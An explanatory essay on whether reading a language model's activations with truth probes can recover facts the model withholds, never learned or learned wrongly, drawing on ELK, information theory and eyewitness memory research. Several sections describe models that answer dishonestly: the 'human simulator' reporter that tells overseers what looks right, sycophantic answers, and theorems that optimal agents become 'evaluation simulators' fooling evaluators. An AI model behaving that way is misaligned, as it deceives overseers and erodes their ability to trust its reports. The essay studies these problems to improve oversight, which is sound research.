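# Can reading a model's internal representations recover truths the model never recorded correctly?

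## The question: hidden, missing and distorted records

Large language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Some of their answers are false, and the people who oversee a model often cannot check them. Some AI researchers therefore try to work out what information a model has from the numbers it computes while handling a question, instead of relying on its answer. This could matter a great deal for safety, because a capable model may have information about its surroundings, or about the effects of its own actions, that its overseers lack. But the numbers do not always contain the truth, and the method cannot work when they don't.

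Suppose someone asks a model when the bridge in a small town opened. The bridge opened in 1913. The model answers 1931.

The model may have learned the right year, so that its internal states carry 1913 even as it writes 1931, perhaps because the user had already guessed 1931 and training had rewarded the model for agreeing with people. This is a *withheld truth*. The record, meaning whatever a model's or a person's internal states carry about a given fact, is correct, but the answer does not reflect it. If the training text never mentioned the bridge, the record is *missing*, and the model produces a year that would suit a bridge of that sort. Or a local history website may have swapped two digits and other sites copied the mistake, so the model learned 1931 the same way it learned everything else. It then has a *distorted record*, a falsehood in place of the fact.

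The user sees "1931" every time, but each case needs a different remedy. If the model is withholding the truth, a good enough reading of its internal states gives 1913, and the overseer can also try to remove whatever pushed the model away from its own record. If the record is missing, there is no date to find in the model. Its most useful answer is "I don't know", and somebody then has to visit the town archive. A distorted record is the worst case for an overseer, because a perfectly accurate reading gives 1931 and so appears to confirm the wrong answer. Somebody has to trace the error to its source or check the date against evidence that the error did not affect.

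Researchers have recognised part of this distinction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) separates models that output falsehoods because they "do not know better" from models that apparently know a statement is false and generate it anyway. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, describes a similar ambiguity. When a character in a model's story gets a factual question wrong, the model may not have known the answer, or it may have predicted that the character wouldn't know or would lie, and the text is the same in each case. Neither formulation separates a model that never learned the fact from one that learned a false version of it.

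### Activations and truth probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers and computes 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. The numbers come without labels, and usually no single number stands for anything a person would recognise. But a list of 5,120 numbers is a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions, and training may have arranged that space so that true statements tend to lie in one direction and false statements in the other.

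A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something from activations. A *truth probe* learns from statements labelled true or false, and researchers then apply it to new statements. Marks and Tegmark build one roughly as follows:

1. They collect simple, uncontroversial statements on one pattern, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and save the activations at one layer, above one token. For LLaMA-2-13B they use layer 15 and the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, because an earlier experiment had suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement there.
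3. They average the activations of the true statements (call this μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻). The difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is a direction in activation space that points from "false" towards "true". For a new statement with activations x, the probe computes p = σ(θᵀx). The product θᵀx measures how far x lies along the direction, and the function σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1.
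4. They test the probe on statements of another kind, such as Spanish translations, comparisons of numbers, or the original sentences with "not" inserted.

Without the last step, a probe could score well by tracking how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true. For plain sentences about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. When the sentences contain "not", the correlation is −0.63, because the model still rates "France" the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned probability would therefore fail on the negated sentences.

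The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a truth probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The score depends on which labels the researchers grade against. If they grade against the facts, a probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will still lose points wherever the model is mistaken.

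Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a method that needs no labels. It turns each yes-no question into a pair of opposite statements and looks for a direction in the model's internal representations along which the two probabilities add up to one and are not both one half. Across five models the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the method's. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that these probes failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets partly in reply, and found that larger models have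 a more general truth direction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) returned to the label-free method and cautioned that the prominent feature it finds may not be knowledge. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested existing and new methods against three realistic complications, and none performed reliably on all of them.

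These methods assume that the model recorded the truth correctly. Marks and Tegmark deliberately kept to statements that their models very likely understood. Burns and colleagues require activations from which a probe trained with labels could already recover the answers. Both choices are sensible for testing whether a truth direction exists, but they also mean that truth and the model's belief coincide almost everywhere in the data, so a good score there cannot show which of the two a probe has found. Logical consistency cannot show this either, because a model that has thoroughly learned the wrong date, 1931, can give that year a probability near one and its denial a probability near zero, which is all the label-free method requires.

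### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows but its overseers cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, explains the problem through a story about a vault.

An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. It relies on a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through possible sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some of these keep the diamond safe, but others end with the diamond gone and a doctored camera showing it in place, and the footage looks equally good in both cases.

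Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor still "knows" about the tampering. It correctly predicted the camera's output after the camera had stopped showing the room, which it could hardly have done without computing somewhere that someone had interfered. As an example, they imagine a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. If this predictor expects to see a diamond *because* a robber will tamper with the camera, the probabilities it assigns to the variables must reflect the tampering.

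So the overseers attach a second output to the predictor, a *reporter*, which shares its internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy scenes, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it will stay honest on hard ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in that training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. They give different answers only when the footage would fool a person. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example in which the diamond is gone but the footage looks unchanged, so the simulator answers "yes" and the translator answers "no". The LessWrong post *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve* explains that the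 simulator need not be trying to please anyone. It reasons to an answer much as a person would, which may be far simpler than learning to extract the answer from the predictor. Trainers' mistakes add to the problem, because training rewards a simulator for copying them.

Christiano and colleagues focus on truths that a model knows but withholds. They count a method as failing only if the model gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better. A critic must therefore argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The researchers also note briefly that if a trick fools the predictor too, the direct translator answers incorrectly, because it has nothing more accurate to translate.

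By this standard, a model that sincerely reports 1931 satisfies ELK. This is hardly a fault in the report, which addresses a different and very hard problem, but even a complete solution to ELK would not correct the wrong date for the town's bridge.

### What it means for a model to believe something

Applying words like "knows" and "believes" to a neural network needs some justification. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and offer informal signs of it instead. For example, some feature of the model's computation should correlate robustly with the fact in question, and the model should perform better *because* of that correlation. The second condition excludes patterns that a probe might detect but the model never uses.

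Marks and Tegmark illustrate one way to test whether a model uses the information in its activations. They had a model judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those it had computed for the same sentence about Toronto. Some replacements, including those at the end of the sentence, shifted the model's answer from "false" towards "true", so the answer evidently depends on what those activations carry.

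As a working definition, a model believes a statement when its activations carry a feature that generally distinguishes what the model treats as true from what it treats as false, across wordings and topics, when that feature marks this statement as true, and when the model's outputs depend on the feature. This definition doesn't require the model to be conscious or the belief to be correct. The feature can work as usual for thousands of bridges and still have the wrong value for one. If a record is missing, the feature would probably have no settled value, or one that shifts with the phrasing of the question. The line between missing and distorted records is blurry, though, because a model that guesses from the look of similar bridges may lean quite firmly towards its guess.

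### Liars and mistaken witnesses

Courts have faced a version of this problem for much longer. Psychologists commonly divide memory into *encoding* (recording information), *storage* (keeping it) and *retrieval* (recalling it). An honest witness's memory of a car crash can fail at any stage. A distracted witness may never encode the colour of the car, just as people focused on a task can miss someone in a gorilla suit walking past. The memory may fade in storage, or a newspaper report may add a detail that the witness later remembers seeing. Such *contamination*, in which false information enters a record from outside, can happen during encoding or long afterwards. A witness may also have stored the right colour but be unable to recall it until a cue brings it back.

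A lying witness remembers the correct colour but reports another. Cross-examination, threats of punishment and lie detectors are all ways to exploit this gap between record and testimony. A sincere but mistaken witness has no such gap, so promising to tell the truth would not change the testimony. A perfect lie detector would pass this witness, and a jury that took the pass as proof of accuracy would be worse off than with no detector.

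The stages carry over to models, with some adjustment. A model encodes a fact when training writes it into the network's weights, or when the model reads a document or an image and forms activations from it. It retrieves a fact when it computes an answer. Storage fits less well because the weights do not fade between questions, although further training can overwrite them. A model can fail to retrieve a fact without anything like a motive. The fact still counts here as a withheld truth, which does not imply that the model lied, because the correct record exists and the answer misses it.

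### Belief, warning, fact

Someone who reads a model's internal states might achieve any of three things, and researchers do not always say which one they mean.

The reading might recover the model's *belief*, which is the goal of ELK and is enough to expose a truth the model is withholding. An honest answer would report the same belief, but it would be truthful only if that belief were correct. If the model's record is distorted, even an accurate reading gives the overseer the distorted version.

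The reading might instead give a *warning* that the belief is unreliable. A model that never learned when the bridge opened could have activations that differ detectably from those it has when it knows a date well. The overseer would not learn the year but would know to look it up. It is much less obvious that a distorted record would leave such a sign. If the model learned 1931 from many consistent pages, just as it learned its correct dates, there may be nothing unusual to detect.

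The reading might instead recover the *fact* itself, 1913, from a model that has recorded 1931. The correct year must then have left some trace alongside the false one, which could happen if the training text included an old newspaper report of the opening as well as the copied websites. The overseer would also need a way to tell which year to trust. If the model contains no trace of 1913, the year has to come from another source.

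## What theory says about recovering lost information

Information theory, which began in 1948 as a theory of communication, applies to a damaged record much as it does to a noisy telephone line. Its basic quantity is the *mutual information* I(T;R) between a fact T and a record R, which is the average number of bits by which seeing R reduces a reader's uncertainty about T. A yes/no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information ranges from zero, if the record is unrelated to the question, to one bit, if the record always settles it.

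### The ceiling on any reading

Let G be the reading, meaning whatever answer a probe or a person reaches by examining R. If the reader has no access to the fact except through the record, the three form a chain, T → R → G, and the *data-processing inequality* holds:

I(T;G) ≤ I(T;R)

Processing a record cannot yield more information about a fact than the record already contains. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves this by writing the information that the record R and a reading of it, G, together carry about the fact T in two ways. It equals I(T;R) + I(T;G|R), and it also equals I(T;G) + I(T;R|G), where the bar means "for someone who already has". I(T;G|R) is zero because a reading of the record adds nothing for someone who already has the record. I(T;R|G) cannot be negative, so I(T;G) cannot exceed I(T;R), however large the probe is or however well it is trained.

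Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, apply the inequality to a chain that runs from a fact through the prompt and the model's hidden state to its answer. They call the information in the hidden state *available* and the information in the answer *used*. The used information can never exceed the available information, but it can be much less. In one task, the prompt assigned words such as "apple" and "banana" to two keys, put 256 filler tokens after each, and asked for the first key's word. The small model Qwen2.5-3B often gave a wrong word from the list. On those trials, a linear probe on its last layer identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. This is a withheld truth, and the inequality does not prevent a reader from recovering it. With a distorted record, the information is lost before it reaches the activations,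 so no reading of the activations can recover it.

*Fano's inequality* turns a shortage of bits into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it as follows. Someone who has the reading and wants the fact can first ask whether the reading is right. If it is wrong with probability ε, that question carries an uncertainty of H₂(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits. In the fraction ε of cases where the reading is wrong, at most K − 1 of the K possible answers remain. The uncertainty left after the reading, H(T|G), therefore obeys

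H(T|G) ≤ H₂(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

When all K answers are equally likely at the outset, a looser bound that is easier to use follows: ε ≥ 1 − (I(T;G) + 1)/log₂ K. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to have opened in any of 100 years, which is 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and the activations carry 3 bits about the date. Across many such bridges, any probe will name the wrong year at least about 40% of the time.

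### A record that flips

The arithmetic is easier for a yes/no question, such as whether a bridge opened before 1920. If half of a thousand bridges did, and a model records each answer incorrectly with probability p, each record carries 1 − H₂(p) bits about the truth. With only two possible answers, the last term of Fano's inequality is zero, which leaves H₂(ε) ≥ H₂(p).

| Probability that the record flips | Bits that survive | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of taking the record at face value |
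|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.278 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Flipping a fifth of the records loses nearly three quarters of the information, because the reader does not know which fifth was flipped. About 500 of the bridges will be recorded as "yes". About 400 of these opened before 1920 and 100 did not, but the record does not show which are which.

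At a probability of 0.5, the record is no more accurate than a coin toss. A probe could still read it perfectly, and the overseer would know exactly what the model believes about each bridge, but those beliefs would provide no evidence about the bridges themselves.

When the probability of a flip is 1, every record is false, but no information is lost, because a reader who knows about the flip can reverse each answer and always be right. The reader has to learn about the flip from outside the records. If either all the records are flipped or none are, checking the date of one bridge is enough to find out which. A truth probe trained on correct labels would learn the reversal without anyone noticing, because the labels fix its direction regardless of which statements the model represents as true. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues cannot determine which answers are true, because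 its conditions hold equally well with "true" and "false" exchanged.

More generally, a reader who knows the rule behind a distortion can undo it if it is one-to-one, meaning that no two facts end up as the same record. Such a distortion leaves mutual information unchanged. If a website swapped the last two digits of every year, 1913 would become 1931 and 1931 would become 1913, and anyone who knew about the swap could restore both. But according to *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), information disappears when different messages converge on the same one. Suppose a clerk who renewed the county's files in 1931 entered that year for every older bridge. Bridges built in 1908, 1913 and 1922 would all be listed as 1931, and a reader who knew exactly what the clerk had done still couldn't recover the original years from those entries.

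The town's bridge is closer to the merged case than it looks. If a website swaps digits only occasionally, some of the bridges it lists under 1931 opened in 1931 and others opened in 1913. Even if the reader knows the rule for the swap, it may not be able to tell which dates were swapped. Most mistakes that a model picks up from its training text are probably isolated in this way, so they are random to the reader.

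Each further corruption loses more information. *Lecture 4* of Xie's course on information theory gives the example of a yes/no value corrupted in two successive steps. If each step flips the value with probability 0.2, the final record is wrong 32% of the time (two flips cancel out) and only 0.096 bits of information survive. Faithful copies lose no more information, but they add none, so a hundred websites that copied 1931 from the first one carry no more information about the bridge than the first one did.

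### Why a probe can succeed on later layers

This seems to conflict with the common finding that a probe can fail on a model's early layers and succeed on later ones, even though the model computes the later layers from the earlier ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain how this can happen in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, using the example of encrypted messages whose public key everyone knows. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain all the information in the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A reader with an ordinary computer can extract almost none of it. Decryption adds no information, but it makes the existing information *usable*.

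To measure this, Xu and colleagues fix a set 𝒱 of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply, for instance all linear probes. A rule that gave probability q to what turned out to be the right answer pays a penalty of −log q. The remaining uncertainty, H_𝒱(T|R), is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the set can achieve with the record in view. Usable information is the amount by which seeing the record lowers that penalty:

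I_𝒱(R → T) = H_𝒱(T|∅) − H_𝒱(T|R)

where ∅ means that the reader sees nothing. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 is narrower, processing can increase it.

Suppose a model stores its answer about the bridge as two numbers, each independently 0 or 1 with even odds, and the answer is "yes" exactly when they differ. Together the numbers contain the full bit of information about the answer, but under this penalty a linear probe given both can do no better than assign a probability of one half every time, so the information it can use is zero. If the next layer computes whether the numbers differ, the same kind of probe can read the answer perfectly from that layer.

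This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits how much even the best possible reader could extract. For any probe that can output the prior odds, usable information can approach that limit but never exceed it. If the pair of numbers encoded a record that had already flipped with probability 0.2, the later layer would raise the probe's usable information from zero to 0.278 bits, but the probe's accuracy could not exceed 80%.

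An overseer should therefore be slow to conclude from a failed probe that a record is missing. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) describes a case from video generation. Other researchers had found that a linear probe did no better than chance at detecting physical plausibility in a model's compressed version of a clip. Ghorbani first applied one fixed nonlinear step, which measured the size of local changes from frame to frame. A linear readout then picked the plausible clip out of a pair 78% of the time.

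Ghorbani also warns against the opposite mistake of taking a successful probe as proof that a model contains information its output lacks. The main experiments used models that turn a sentence into human movement by removing noise step by step. At each step, the model also estimates the finished motion. The usual comparisons suggested that the model's layers contained physical information that this estimate lacked. When Ghorbani tuned the readouts of both with equal care, adding a layer to the estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01. The one exception came early in the process, when one model's layers added about 0.08 in R², the share of variation explained, to predictions of how fast a jumping body would fall. That gap shrank as the estimate improved.

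This criticism does not apply to the probe of Karim and colleagues. Their model's answer was a single word from a known list, which needs no interpretation, so a probe that is more accurate than the answer has found information the answer leaves out. Ghorbani's models output an entire motion, and a weak readout can easily miss information in it.

A fairer test, conditional probing, trains one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus a layer. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), researchers who tried this on language models found that deeper layers add more to the initial word representations than probing the two separately had suggested.

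### Inferring a fact from its neighbours

Someone who hopes to recover the truth from a mistaken model can reasonably object that the record in the flipped-record example stood alone, whereas beliefs are connected to other beliefs. A model that wrongly records the bridge as opening in 1931 may also correctly record that a flood damaged it in 1916, the foundry that cast its girders closed in 1920, and the mayor who opened it died in 1921. These facts are all hard to reconcile with 1931, and someone who read them could work out that the bridge opened before 1920 despite the model's error.

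The inequality permits this. If the reader sees the neighbouring records N as well as R, the ceiling becomes I(T;R,N) = I(T;R) + I(T;N|R), which is never lower than I(T;R). For example, a record that flips with probability 0.2 and reads "after 1920" makes "after" four times as likely as "before" on its own. Suppose the reader also finds the record of the 1916 flood, which is 19 times as likely to turn up if the bridge opened before 1920 as if it opened later. The odds become 19 to 4 in favour of "before", a probability of about 83%. This assumes that errors in the two records are independent.

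Science has some famous examples of people inferring facts that nobody had recorded. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) recall that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle observed the planet in September 1846, about one degree from its calculated position.

That inference worked because the orbit of Uranus depends on Neptune, the observations of Uranus were good, and their errors had no common source that could mimic a planet's effect. Many everyday facts have much weaker links to other evidence. The date of a small bridge, for example, may be unrelated to anything else the model has learned, in which case I(T;N|R) is close to zero. Other evidence may also support the falsehood. If the websites describe an opening ceremony in 1931 as well, a search for consistency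 will reinforce the error.

Even a real contradiction only shows that there is an error, without identifying it. A reader told that a flood hit a bridge in 1916 and that the bridge opened in 1931 might reasonably decide that the flood hit an older bridge on the same site.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that extra computation can improve access to "consequences already implicit in fixed data" but cannot raise the limit on what can be recovered. Whether models do correct implanted falsehoods by reasoning longer is an empirical question.

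Even when the method succeeds, it infers the truth rather than reading it from the model. Marks and Tegmark could check what their model's answers depended on by replacing activations and seeing whether the answers changed. In the bridge example, there may be no activations that represent 1913 as the opening date, and so nothing comparable to replace. The conclusion rests on the neighbouring records and the reader's own judgement about floods and foundries, and a historian with a good library could reach it without the model. An honest model would keep answering 1931 unless it did the same reasoning itself, in which case its belief would change and a new reading would find the updated belief.

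### Honest and truthful answers in causal diagrams

Friedl and colleagues base a formal theory of ELK on the gap between belief and fact. They use *causal influence diagrams*, in which circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for decisions, diamonds for reward, and arrows for causal influence. An arrow into a decision means that the agent, here the AI system, has the information from the arrow's source when it decides. In their running example, the agent is a weather reporter that receives a question along with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then chooses an answer. Sunshine is *latent* because no instrument measures it, but it affects the measurements, so the agent may be able to guess it.

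Every situation has two diagrams. The true model, M∗, represents how the environment works, and the agent's model, Mᴬ, represents how the agent thinks it works. Under Definition 5, an answer y to a question about Y is *truthful* if and only if Y = y in M∗. Under Definition 6, an answer is *honest* if and only if no other value is more probable under Mᴬ, given what the agent observes, so an honest answer is the agent's best guess. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is still honest when the linesmen get a call wrong. A referee who overrules a correct call because they wrongly believe the linesmen took bribes is also honest.

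Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. The agent's observations must single out one value, and that value must be almost certainly true. In suitable environments, the best guesses of any agent above some threshold of capability are then always right. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent performing almost optimally under every change to its environment must have learned an almost accurate causal model of it. If the true model M∗ gives the true answer probability 1, and the agent's model Mᴬ is close enough to M∗, then Mᴬ gives that answer a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess.

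The first condition is very demanding, because "almost certainly" here means with probability 1. If the agent's only evidence is a record that flips with probability 0.2, the condition fails, and the agent's honest answers will be right at most 80% of the time, however capable it is. A record that always flips meets the condition, because a capable agent can learn to reverse it.

The other two theorems concern training, where an evaluator scores the agent's answers:

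- **Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest. It gives the answers that the evaluator will accept. Friedl and colleagues call this an *evaluation simulator*, and it generalises the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues.
- **Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. A training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

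The proof of Theorem 5.2 formalizes the problem of the two reporters in the vault story by treating the goal of giving true answers and the goal of matching the evaluator as earning the same reward throughout training. The theorem establishes only a risk. It also doesn't rule out that reading internal representations could help, since a strategy that inspected an agent's beliefs and favoured honest agents would not be indifferent between the two goals.

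### When the agent is wrong about what it observes

If such a strategy worked and the weather reporter always gave its best guess, the usefulness of its answers would depend on another assumption. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent has a correct belief about the value of every variable it observes. They do this so that the agent's beliefs are always well defined, which is reasonable in a theory about honesty. But the assumption excludes mistaken observation, one of the main ways a record can go wrong.

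Their own example of a broken instrument still satisfies the assumption. The wind gauge at the weather station jams and from then on always shows "no wind". The agent observes the reading, not the wind itself, and it is right about the reading. It also learns of the jam, so a capable agent stops repeating the reading and answers from its general expectations about wind or from other measurements. If half of all days are windy and the agent has no other measurements, its honest answer is right on half the days, because the jammed gauge gives no information about the wind. But the agent's model includes the jam, so its confidence is an appropriate 50%, which warns the overseer that the answer is unreliable even though the overseer can't learn from it whether the day is windy.

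Now suppose nobody tells the agent. It receives the same input on stormy and calm days and still trusts the gauge, so its honest answer is always "no wind". This answer is again right on half the days, but the agent is now nearly certain each time, so it no longer shows the uncertainty that would warn us of a possible error. Friedl and colleagues largely avoid this case by defining an agent as a map from changes in the environment to ways of acting, which in effect means the agent is told of every change.

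Without that assumption, the fault can be inside the agent. Suppose the gauge works perfectly, but the agent's record of the reading can flip before the agent uses it. An honest answer reports the recorded value. If the record flips with probability 0.2, honest answers are right on 80% of days, and the agent is just as confident on the other days because it believes it saw the reading. If the probability is 0.5, its answers are no better than a coin toss, but its confidence is unchanged. If the probability is 1, every honest answer is false. This last agent could be the most useful of the three, since an overseer who knew about the flip could reverse each answer and always learn the weather.

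One could keep the assumption by redrawing the diagram with the internal record between the gauge and the decision, and treating that record as what the agent observes. The agent is then right about its observations by construction, but the gauge reading becomes a latent variable. When the record flips at random, the agent can no longer guess the wind with certainty, and Theorem 4.1 does not apply.

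One advantage of the new diagram is that Mᴬ can now include the agent's own error rate. An agent that has learned that its record flips with probability 0.2 gives the same answers as one that hasn't, and is right equally often, but it is 80% confident in them instead of nearly certain. An overseer who could read that confidence from the agent's activations would know how far to trust its answers.

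Rewarding true answers would not reliably make such an agent honest. If its record always reverses the truth, the agent could keep its false belief and still receive full reward by stating the opposite of what it believes. Its answers would then be true but dishonest. A capable agent would more likely discover the reversal and correct its model.

### Tarski's theorem and truth probes

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues for a limit that would hold even if every record in a model were correct. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own complete definition of truth. Jansma applies this to probes with the sentence "The truth probe scores this sentence as false." The probe is wrong either way, because the sentence is false if the probe scores it as true and true if the probe scores it as false. English can describe the probe,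 so no probe can be right about every English sentence.

Graded scores resolve only some self-referential sentences. "This sentence is not true" can consistently score one half, because a value x equals its negation 1 − x when x is one half, but a sentence stating that its own score is below one half has no consistent score.

The argument is sound, but it has little bearing on everyday facts because the proof gives no minimum error rate for sentences that don't refer to the probe, such as a sentence about a bridge. Jansma trained a small probe on 120 labelled sentences, using activations from Qwen3.5-4B. It classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, and its only mistakes were in arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its scores on the paradoxical sentences were erratic. An overseer might encounter such sentences when asking a model about its own monitoring, but is unlikely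 to when asking about everyday facts such as the wind.

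## Laboratory studies of distorted human memory, including brain scans

The formal theory of ELK assumes that an agent is right about whatever it observes. Human witnesses are often wrong, and a court can seldom tell because it has no record of the event to check against. Psychologists avoid this problem by showing people a film or a set of slides, manipulating what they notice or what they hear afterwards, and comparing each answer with the original. In about fifty years of this work, they have shown in some detail how sincere witnesses make mistakes. Since the 1990s, researchers have also looked for signs of these mistakes in brain activity, which is the closest human parallel to probing a model's activations.

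### Details that never went in

Most failures of encoding are unsurprising. *Eyewitness Recall and Testimony*, by Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith, describes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate experiments) in which Shapiro and Penrod found that people who saw a face for less time made fewer correct identifications and more false ones. Witnesses remember more of what they saw in daylight than at night. People who do a second task while they watch, such as counting backwards in threes, later report fewer details and get more of them wrong.

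Other meta-analyses have estimated how much particular factors impair eyewitness memory. An effect size expresses the gap between two groups in a unit that allows comparison across experiments. For percentages near 50, an effect size of 0.2 means a gap of about ten points. *Weapon focus* is the tendency to look at a weapon rather than at the person holding it. Steblay's 1992 meta-analysis estimated its effect at 0.13 for picking the culprit out of a lineup and 0.55 for describing him or her, so the presence of a weapon lowers accuracy by perhaps six or seven points in lineups and a good deal more in descriptions. Deffenbacher and colleagues (2004) found that high stress lowered performance by about 0.31, both for identifying a person and for recalling details of the crime.

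Meissner and Brigham (2001) pooled 39 articles, with nearly 5,000 participants, on memory for faces of people's own and other races. People were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face correctly if it was of their own race, and 1.56 times as likely to wrongly recognise a face they had never seen if it was of another race. Poor encoding evidently produces confident-looking errors as well as gaps.

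Pansky and colleagues cite an experiment by Brewer and Treyens in which people spent a short time in an office and later recalled typical office objects that it did not contain. Nobody had misinformed them. They had used their general knowledge of offices to fill gaps in their memory, which replaced missing details with false ones.

A careful witness can avoid this by saying "I don't know." Suppose a crime scene contains 20 details, and a witness recalls 10 of them plus two that were never there. Pansky and colleagues would score this witness at 50% for quantity (10 of 20) but 83% for accuracy (10 of 12). Answering "I don't know" does not lower the accuracy score. Hope, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, has catalogued the reasons for that answer, which include distraction and reduced mental capacity during the event as well as deliberate evasion. An interviewer who wrongly assumes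 evasion will press for a detail the witness never had, and the witness may invent one.

### Contamination after the event

In 1974 Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a short film of a car crash. They asked a third of the students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, asked another third the same question with "smashed into", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of the group not asked about speed.

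The review *An overview of the neuro-cognitive processes* describes how such information can "replace or transform" an old memory. The broken glass is weak evidence for that, because anyone who believes that two cars smashed together might reasonably infer it. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) planted a more arbitrary detail. In their main experiment, 195 students watched slides of a red Datsun that stopped at a junction and then knocked down a pedestrian. Some students saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign. A later question mentioned the sign in passing, correctly for some and wrongly for others. When the students then had to choose between two slides, one with each sign, 75% of the correctly informed group picked the slide they had seen. Only 41% of the misled group did, which is below the 50% expected by chance, so the question had pulled people towards the wrong sign.

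The false information can also come from another witness. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed pairs of people a video of a girl in a university office. The partners believed they had watched the same video, but the camera angles differed, and only one angle showed the girl taking money from a wallet. Among people who discussed the video with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they could have learned only from the discussion. Of those who had not seen the theft, 60% said the girl was guilty of it. Psychologists call this *memory conformity*, and Ito and colleagues (2019) reproduced a related version of the effect in ten countries. Agreement between witnesses who have talked to each other is therefore little better as evidence than agreement between the websites that copied 1931 from one another.

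The basic misinformation effect still replicates with new materials. For *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory* (2023), Shao, Li and colleagues wrote eight stories about events such as phone theft and school bullying, and told each in 50 pictures. Three hours later, participants read a text that changed some details. In a test the next day, participants in the misled group chose the planted detail 41% of the time and another wrong detail that had not been planted 9% of the time.

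### Whether the original memory survives

These experiments show that misinformation changes what people report. Loftus and her colleagues argued in the 1970s that it also changes the memory itself, replacing the old detail with the new one. McCloskey and Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the reports could be explained without any change to the memory. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) illustrated the objection with an imaginary participant, Mike, who sees a hammer, reads about a screwdriver and then reports the screwdriver. Mike could do this even if the text had not damaged any memory of the hammer. He may never have noticed the hammer, he may remember both tools and trust the text more than what he saw, or he may remember neither and guess.

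To find out, McCloskey and Zaragoza changed the final question. Their *modified test* runs as follows:

1. Participants watch slides in which a maintenance man enters an office and repairs a chair. One group sees him use a hammer. (Other groups see a wrench or a screwdriver, so that no tool has a built-in advantage.)
2. They read an account of the scene. For misled participants it calls the tool a screwdriver. For the control participants it mentions only "a tool".
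3. In the standard test, they choose between hammer and screwdriver. In the modified test, they choose between hammer and wrench, and the wrench has appeared in neither the slides nor the account.
4. The researchers compare the misled participants with the controls.

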